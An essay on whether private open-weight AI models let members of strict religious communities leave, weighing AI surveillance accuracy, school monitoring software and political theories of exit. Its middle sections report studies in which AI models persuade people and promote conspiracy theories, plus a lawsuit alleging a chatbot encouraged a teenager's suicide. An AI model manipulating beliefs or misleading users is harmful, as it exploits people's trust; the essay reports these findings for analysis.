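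| | Hidden device | No hidden device | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are correct. The system catches nearly all the hidden devices, but far more people don't have one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. For 90% of flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

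Repeating the test on everyone produces more false flags. If the AI checked everyone monthly and its mistakes were random, about 46% of the people without a hidden device would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. A second check on just the flagged people helps if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates, about 16 people with devices and two or three without would still be flagged after it. A bedroom search could be that second check, but another AI reading the same messages would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

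The harm from a false alarm depends on how the community responds. A father who responds to one by gently questioning his daughter does little harm. A school that expelled every flagged pupil would expel almost three innocent pupils for each one with a device. Leaders might still find an inaccurate system useful, because people who expect a search may never buy a second phone.

The 90% detection rate is also generous. An AI on an approved phone can't see a laptop that never goes online, so it would have to infer its existence from an unfamiliar word, a new kind of question or a sudden drop in use at night. Reading a library book or talking to a cousin could produce the same signs. Microphones and cameras at home would reveal more, and Shlegeris's scenario seems to require something like them. There appears to be no published test of whether an AI can find hidden devices this way, so this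 step of his argument is conjecture.

### What monitoring software has found in schools

The closest real data come from American schools. Thousands of school districts use AI-assisted software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts that the Lawrence, Kansas, school district received over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework.

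This two-thirds figure is a share of alerts, so it is comparable to the 73% in the illustration (49 wrong flags out of 67), not the 5% false-alarm rate. It doesn't measure how many pupils the software wrongly flagged or how many real dangers it missed. The AI Incident Database reports that Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material before passing it to schools, and that a lawsuit in Lawrence alleges the company leaves this work to outside contractors. If staff do check it, the nonissues in Lawrence had already passed human review.

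Monitoring can also flag a large share of pupils. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that alerts flagged about 10% of pupils in the Vancouver, Washington, school district within a year. At the district's arts school the figure was about one in four, and one girl had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received only about 500 alerts in four years, though 72 of the cases ended in involuntary hospital admissions. The two districts may count alerts differently.

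Nobody outside the companies can judge the software's overall accuracy because, as Lurye notes, they keep their false-alarm rates private. The digital-rights group EFF objects that Gaggle's claim to have saved 5,790 lives rests on measures the company designed. But officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Monitoring can be very fast on the devices it covers. A pupil in Florida told Lurye that two others typed a threat against a teacher on a school computer, then deleted it, and that staff took them away about five minutes later. The software can't monitor other devices. When Gaggle mistook photographs from a class in Lawrence for nudity and removed them, some pupils could prove the mistake only because they had copies on their own devices.

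Newsday reports that records from the Vancouver schools show monitoring alerts may have outed at least six pupils to school officials, after the pupils wrote about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender. A public school would regard that as a harmful side effect, but strict religious leaders might consider it the software's purpose.

These figures come mostly from 2023 and 2024. After police arrested a Tennessee girl over an offensive joke, her mother complained that the software reacted to stray words and ignored their context. Current AI models can follow a whole conversation and would probably make fewer such mistakes.

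### A strong community assistant and a weak private one

Suppose a girl's hidden laptop is never found. She may spend an hour a week with the small model on it and the rest of her time with a much stronger assistant that the community controls. That assistant taught her to read, can recognize her moods, and can argue for the faith at any hour. On this view, the community doesn't need to stop every leak because it can teach her more and argue more persuasively than whatever gets in.

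There is good evidence that AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts, including elite debaters. It also warns that access to the most powerful systems could come to decide who wins contests of persuasion. A community with only human teachers might therefore struggle against an outside chatbot, while one with its own powerful assistant would have the advantage.

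The size of that advantage is less clear. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, and measured their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. With each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, it shifted people's views by about 1.6 points more. By the study's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained with nearly 300 times as much computing power as Llama 3 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. That implies a gap of about four points between the two. A conversation with a leading model shifted people's views by roughly nine to twelve points.

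Training for persuasion can close much of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues raised a small open model from about six points to nine, level with one version of GPT-4o, by generating at least a dozen replies at each turn and choosing the most persuasive. But a version of GPT-4o chose the replies, so a teenager couldn't run this setup on her laptop. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, another 2026 study, points out that such comparisons stopped at GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and today's best models are stronger.

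Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added surprisingly little to their effect, less than half a point on average. This is some evidence against the idea that an assistant could keep a child in the faith by tailoring its words to her. But the researchers gave the models only a short statement of each person's opinion and some basic facts, not a record of a whole childhood, so how persuasive an assistant that had raised someone would be is still conjecture.

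The community's assistant could also try to reverse the private model's effect on a person's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, though the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. A further conversation correcting the people the AI had misled lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started.

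That looks encouraging for whoever speaks last, but the correction had advantages that a community might lack. It came immediately, it rebutted specific claims, and most of the theories were false. An assistant that has no access to the girl's secret conversation can't respond to it in the same way. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only truthful arguments, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed roughly as effective at debunking them. By analogy, a six-thousand-year-old Earth would be harder for an honest community assistant to defend than belief in God, which no experiment can settle.

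A community could warn its children that outside AI will try to win them over, but the evidence is mixed on whether such warnings work. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them about a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice that a chatbot was meant to persuade people about a policy reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points. Neither study tested a warning from a teacher the listener had trusted since childhood.

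One reply to the imbalance argument is that the private model only has to raise a doubt that the girl can't put out of her mind, while the community has to answer every doubt for years. The evidence for this is mixed. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only 36% to 42% of the change in people's opinions remained a month after they talked to GPT-4o, so a doubt from a single conversation may largely fade. A private model is available every night, but the study didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The models in these experiments were also trying to persuade people, whereas a private model would mostly answer questions.

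Another reply is that a chatbot may create the demand that access alone did not create in Beijing. A chatbot can start with whatever the girl already wants to know, and each answer may prompt another question, as happened with Malki. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message did. Their participants talked for seven turns on average, although they needed only two to get paid. But the researchers had recruited these people and chosen the subject. To find out whether a chatbot creates demand by itself, someone would have to repeat the Beijing experiment with a local model in place of the VPN, and nobody appears to have done so.

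The community's assistant could hold her attention in the same way, and she could use it openly. It might answer many of her questions before she thought of asking anyone else. But if she knows that it reports to her parents, she probably won't ask it the questions that trouble her most, and the weaker private model may be her only source of answers to those.

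## Whether open weights can guarantee a right of exit

If a private model's answers persuade that girl that she wants a different life, she still has to leave her community. Political theorists have argued since the early 1990s about what makes a person free to leave, and none of the main theories supports the claim that downloadable models guarantee that freedom. Under the most permissive theory, she is free to leave even if she has no model. The stricter theories require things a model can't supply, such as schooling and a way to earn a living.

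The argument for the claim has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A community may govern itself as it likes if its members can leave.
2. Members can leave only if they know of other ways to live.
3. Open-weight models make that knowledge impossible to withhold.
4. Open-weight models therefore secure members' ability to leave.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Premise 2 makes knowledge necessary for leaving, but the argument also needs knowledge to be sufficient. A passport is necessary for flying abroad, for example, but someone who has one may not have the fare. The theorists who think knowledge matters all require more than knowledge.

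### A bare freedom to leave

Premise 1 is closest to the view of the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, which *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’ in the Political Theory* (Fagan, 2006) sets out largely in Kukathas's own words. Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities "operating in a sea of mutual toleration". The state may not judge or interfere in a community's way of life, but no community may force anyone to join or stay. Members have "an inalienable right" to leave, whether or not the community recognises it. This is their only fundamental right, because every other right either derives from it or is the community's to grant.

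On this view, wanting to leave is reason enough. Kukathas doubts that careful choice matters as much in anyone's life as many liberals suppose, and says that people often come to the activities they most cherish by whim or accident. His theory therefore does not depend on premise 2. A woman who has never imagined another life is free to leave as long as nobody would stop her, and losing a lot by leaving would make her decision harder without making her less free. His 1992 essay *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* does stress one outside condition, that the wider society must be open to people who leave, but a model on a laptop does not affect that openness.

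The theory has a practical advantage, since a government can apply it without deciding whose upbringing was good enough. But some readers who share Kukathas's tolerance want a stronger right of exit. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, would let associations discriminate and restrict their members' speech, but insists that exit be a real option, which in a modern Western country requires at least an education for everyone.

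Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes the strongest case for premise 1, a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Otsuka. He imagines an enormous archipelago with more good islands than anyone needs. If people could really move between them, he suggests, respect for their choices would require everyone to accept even oppressive islands as legitimate. The experiment supports the premise only where leaving is far easier than it is for a young Hasidic mother, who has no comparable place to go.

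William Galston, who also defends wide freedom for groups, limits the premise on grounds unrelated to exit. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, he presumes that groups may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning, and he puts the burden of proof on the state. But he says the state must still prevent great evils. He notes that American courts allow religious groups to sacrifice animals, and that nobody thinks they should allow human sacrifice. By the same reasoning, a community can't justify beating children on the grounds that they may leave at eighteen.

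### What a community may make leaving cost

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry divides the costs of leaving a community into three kinds to work out which ones the community may impose. Intrinsic costs, such as losing a church's sacraments, are part of no longer belonging, and no government could remove them. Associative costs arise when other people use their freedom to choose their company, as when old friends stop calling. External costs are losses that the group has no right to inflict, such as getting a leaver fired from a job unrelated to religion. Barry argues that only external costs justify state intervention.

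When Haredi parents stop inviting a son for the Sabbath because he left the community, they are clearly imposing an associative cost, however cruel it feels. A school that expels a girl because her brother left is harder to classify. The school is choosing whom to associate with, but it is also punishing a child for someone else's decision, and in Israel it may be doing so with public money.

Communal property is another hard case. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony, a Christian community that holds all property in common, expelled members who had joined another church. They had worked there for years and sued for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had agreed to own nothing individually. One judge dissented, arguing that such terms left members with no real freedom to change their religion.

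A local model changes none of these costs. It might tell a leaver which of them are unlawful, though not reliably.

### Girls for whom exit is unrealistic

Susan Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn to put other people's wishes first. A girl may also love her culture so much that leaving it is unthinkable. Okin objects to making her choose between her culture and fair treatment when her brothers don't have to.

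Fagan draws a related distinction between having a right of exit and being able to use it. People deliberate with values their culture gave them, so a culture can weaken the ability they would need to reject it. He concludes that some women effectively have no option of leaving. A reply to Okin's earlier work in Boston Review likewise calls exit crucial but insufficient when girls have been taught to accept subordination.

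Okin's pattern only partly fits the Haredim. Haredi girls in Israel usually study more mathematics and English than their brothers, because many of them will support a husband who studies full-time. A young woman may therefore be better prepared for work outside the community than the boys she grew up with, but have less privacy and fewer devices, and be expected to marry earlier. A private model would help with the lack of privacy and devices only if she already had her own device and somewhere to use it.

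Okin's critics doubt that outsiders can fix this. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, takes her to mean that minorities should get no group rights until they reform themselves, and calls this impractical, dangerous and counterproductive. He also warns against reading restrictions too simply. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands wore the headscarf partly to reassure their parents that school wouldn't corrupt them, which made it easier for them to take part in school life. A Haredi student who carries a kosher phone so that her parents will let her go to college may be making a similar bargain, even if outsiders see the filter only as a barrier.

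Will Kymlicka, a liberal defender of minority rights, distinguishes a group's protection against outsiders from the restrictions it places on its own members. As Halley explains in *Culture Constrains*, he argues that such protection needn't threaten members' autonomy. Halley thinks cultural rights have much deeper problems. An information filter illustrates her doubt, because it keeps the outside world out only by limiting what members can read. On Kymlicka's principles, a filter that members may switch off looks acceptable, but one that the community enforces by expelling children from school does not.

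### A local model against Galston's four conditions

Galston (2006), in *On the Reemergence of Political Pluralism*, expects that enforcing exit rights, "suitably understood", along with basic citizenship rights, will usually be enough to protect individuals from groups. His earlier book *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) gives the fullest account of what such exit rights require. Members must have chances to learn about other ways of life and be able to assess them. They must be free of brainwashing and other nonphysical coercion. They must also be equipped to take part in at least one way of life outside the group.

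A private local model helps most with knowledge, since it can describe other lives, answer follow-up questions and keep no record. But premise 3, that open weights make this knowledge impossible to withhold, is too strong. Open weights don't help someone who has no suitable device or has never heard of local models. Other sources were also already providing such knowledge. Michal, one of David and Shomron's interviewees, said that her feminism came from books and that even the introduction to her copy of *Pride and Prejudice* promoted it. Nearly all Haredim in Bnei Brak must know that secular Israelis exist. A local model also lets them ask privately how secular people live and why.

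A small model run at home deserves a middling score on the capacity to assess alternatives. It can set out the arguments for and against a belief, and a patient reader can get better at weighing them. But more information doesn't always help people decide. When David and Shomron's interviewees met conflicting claims online after leaving, they seldom believed the fringe version, but its existence convinced them that the subject was controversial, and some decided it was safest not to choose. Schools and argumentative friends teach people to get past that point, and a small model that is sometimes wrong is a poor substitute for them.

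The psychological condition is the hardest to score. A model may ease the loneliness that keeps doubters quiet, as an online model did for Malki, but it can't stop a committee from threatening to expel someone's children. It might also become a source of pressure itself. Religious leaders raise this objection, and it deserves a proper answer.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Galston's *Liberal Pluralism* questions whether his theory is strict enough about practices that deprive people of information about contraception. It says he needs a more detailed argument to show that such practices don't amount to a kind of imprisonment. If withholding facts can imprison someone, a local model that supplies those facts makes that person somewhat freer, even if they never leave the community.

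A model helps least with preparing people for life outside the community. Most of David and Shomron's interviewees had trouble for years with spreadsheets, official forms and online banking. One interviewee, also called David and in his fifties, said he wanted to learn Excel but expected to fail, and ended up doing nothing. A model could coach him, but having the technology was not enough for the interviewees, who quickly bought the devices they lacked and still had these difficulties. Employers will also want qualifications, which a model cannot award.

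Galston requires all of these conditions to be met. On his account, a member who knows about other lives but has no way to earn a living in one of them lacks a meaningful right of exit, however good her AI model is.

### Children and the open future

Adults arguably stay by choice, but a child never chose to join, has no legal power to leave, and depends on the people who run the filter. Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) offers the best-known principle for such cases. Feinberg argues that children have some rights "in trust", which they can't use until they grow up but which adults can violate in advance. For example, someone who cripples a baby violates its right to walk down the street, even though it can't walk yet. Similarly, parents wrong a child if their choices leave her with important options already closed when she reaches adulthood.

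Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every future open, and that trying to would be bad for children. Some lives require an early start and years of commitment. A child who samples six religions for a month each doesn't learn what it is like to belong to one, so a devout life may be as closed to her as a secular life is to others. Her objection applies with some force to chatbots, which can summarise any way of life in a paragraph but can't immerse a child in it.

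Mills is right that openness can't mean an equal chance at everything. A more modest version of Feinberg's principle still holds, that an eighteen-year-old should be able to build a decent life elsewhere if she wants one. Illiteracy in the national language or marriage at seventeen would threaten that far more than lacking a private chatbot at eleven. The principle therefore supports schooling more strongly than unsupervised access to AI.

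The US Supreme Court faced much the same question in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three Amish fathers had refused to send their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, to high school, although Wisconsin required attendance until sixteen. A court fined each father five dollars. The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on religious freedom grounds. It found that one or two more years of school would add little to the practical training Amish teenagers got at home, and would expose them at a formative age to values at odds with their faith. Wisconsin argued that young people who later left the community would be unprepared. The Court called this speculative, since nobody had shown that Amish leavers became a burden on society or lacked useful skills.

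Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He agreed with the ruling only for Frieda Yoder, the one child of the three who had testified that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds. He wanted the courts to hear the other two, because a child might wish to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with Amish tradition to do so. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that the case involved no dispute between them and their children.

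Douglas's remedy is hard to use in a close-knit community, because a fifteen-year-old who tells a judge that she wants more schooling still has to live with her family and neighbours afterwards. She could tell a private model the same thing at no risk, but the model can't order anyone to send her to school.

The majority also relied on what the Amish taught instead. In 1972, someone who left the community could find work using farming or carpentry skills. A boy who has spent his teens studying the Talmud and reads little English would find that harder, so the ruling is a doubtful precedent for schools that leave out mathematics.

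Parents still have a good claim to decide what reaches a young child. Galston cites *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, in which the Supreme Court stopped Oregon from forcing all children into state schools and held that a child "is not the mere creature of the State". The same ruling let states require every child to attend some school. Applied to filters, it would let parents choose most of what an eleven-year-old sees while the state insists that she learn certain things. The parents' claim weakens as she gets older. By seventeen, when she may soon marry, she has urgent reasons to ask questions her parents don't want her to ask.

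### The community's case against the private chatbot

Parents outside religious communities also fear what a chatbot may do to a child. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself, which the company disputes. That autumn Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The Ger rabbis set a similar limit a few months later for very different reasons. A local model has fewer protections than either company's product, because nobody can see a conversation going wrong and the model can't alert anyone.

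The community can also invoke Galston's psychological condition in its own favor. If members must be free of manipulation, that should include manipulation by a machine that is always available, agrees too readily and came from a company with no stake in their lives. The experiments on AI persuasion lend support to this argument. A lonely nineteen-year-old who talks to a model every night for three months and then leaves may have exchanged one influence she couldn't resist for another. If leaving was a mistake, she bears the loss. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, as Fagan reports, holds that a cultural community gives its members rootedness and a stability that no voluntary club can replace. Someone who leaves may not recover these elsewhere, and her family may not take her back.

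These are strong reasons to keep a young child away from an unsupervised model, but weaker reasons to keep adults away from one. Most adults meet persuasive people and machines all the time, and a community that uses its own AI to teach and advise can't object to persuasion as such. Galston defines tolerance as moral competition "through recruitment and persuasion alone", and a community that blocks every rival voice is not taking part in that competition. The manipulation argument supports giving members a better outside source, such as a trained person bound by confidentiality, but it doesn't justify leaving them without any.

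The community can also reply that most members with a filter seem content with it. Respecting their choice requires outsiders to allow the filter, but not to help enforce it against a member who has changed her mind.

### What a guarantor would have to do

Even the narrower claim that open weights guarantee the part of exit that depends on information is a strong one, because a guarantee matters most when things go wrong. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argues that people have a right to something only if society has arranged to protect their enjoyment of it against the standard threats. For a girl in a filtered household, those threats include a search of her bedroom, a lack of money and a sister who reports her. A local model protects her against none of them, and it is most useful to members who already have money and privacy.

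A guarantee should also last. Open weights are more dependable than a website or a charity in one narrow sense, because no publisher can recall the copies already on people's drives, but everything those copies depend on is less secure.

New releases come from a few companies, which publish weights when it suits them and owe nothing to members of religious communities. If the companies stopped, the practical advice in the last published models would soon be out of date. If phones that accept only approved apps became normal, a member might have to run models on an old laptop kept offline, and would lose access when it broke.

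Legislatures could also restrict the publication of powerful models, perhaps for reasons unrelated to religion, such as fear of biological weapons. Files already published would still circulate, but app stores would drop the programs that run them. Keeping a copy might become an offence. A girl who now breaks only her parents' rules would then be breaking the law, and a teacher who wanted to help her would have reason to hesitate.

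Nobody is answerable if any of this happens, so a member whose model gives her a disconnected phone number has no one to complain to. By contrast, a citizen can sue a state that fails to provide schooling, and a helpline that reveals a caller's secret can lose its funding.

### Other safeguards

Four other safeguards could provide some of the protection that a model can't. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because no study has compared the safeguards directly.

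| Safeguard | Knowledge | Capacity to assess | Freedom from pressure | Fitness for life outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private local model | High | Medium | Mixed | Low | Needs a hidden device; can be wrong |
| Required schooling | Medium | High | Low | High | Communities resist it politically |
| Confidential helpline | Medium | Medium | High | Low | A phone filter can block the number |
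| Leavers' organisation | High | Medium | High | High | Members may fear it |
| Duty on community AI | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Parents may read the questions |

Schooling is the only one of these that reaches children who have never thought of leaving, and it helps them without requiring them to reveal any doubts. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists who see only a choice between leaving groups alone and protecting their weaker members have overlooked how the state itself helps make those members vulnerable. Her argument applies to Israel, where, according to David and Shomron, Haredi communities depend heavily on public money, including for tuition. A state that pays for schools that omit mathematics helps make exit unrealistic, and it could attach conditions to the money without raiding anyone's home. But conditions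 need political support. New York requires private schools to give an education substantially equivalent to that of state schools, and in 2025 its legislature, under pressure from Hasidic groups, gave private schools easier ways to comply.

A confidential helpline puts the caller in touch with a person who can recognise danger, call the police and give a phone number that works today. Britain's Childline is free to call, and its number doesn't appear on phone bills, which matters in a house where parents read them. Kosher phones can block such services, and women in Israel have complained that they couldn't reach abuse hotlines. A rule that no filter may block recognised helplines would be a small concession for communities, since it opens no websites. Leaders might answer that a counsellor with secular assumptions is an outside influence too. A community could reasonably ask for counsellors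 who know its way of life, provided they don't report to its rabbis.

Organisations for people who leave come closest to meeting all four of Galston's conditions. Footsteps in New York and Hillel in Israel put people in touch with others who have left and help them with education and work. Hillel also offers emergency housing. But community members have to trust these groups before seeking their help, and Malki couldn't do that until a year after she left. A frightened person could use a private model to find out what such a group does before she rings it.

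A duty on community AI would require any assistant that a community gives its members to answer questions about leaving truthfully. It would help people who have no second device, and members could use the approved assistant without hiding it. But a broad duty would make a religious body speak against its beliefs, and American courts would probably resist it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made centres opposed to abortion tell women about state-funded abortions.

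A narrower duty might survive, such as one requiring only that the assistant not lie about a member's legal rights, give a helpline number on request, and not report the question to anyone. An inspector could test the first two requirements in a few minutes by typing in questions. The third would be much harder to check because the inspector would have to find out who reads the logs, and a girl who wasn't sure who reads them would be wise not to ask.
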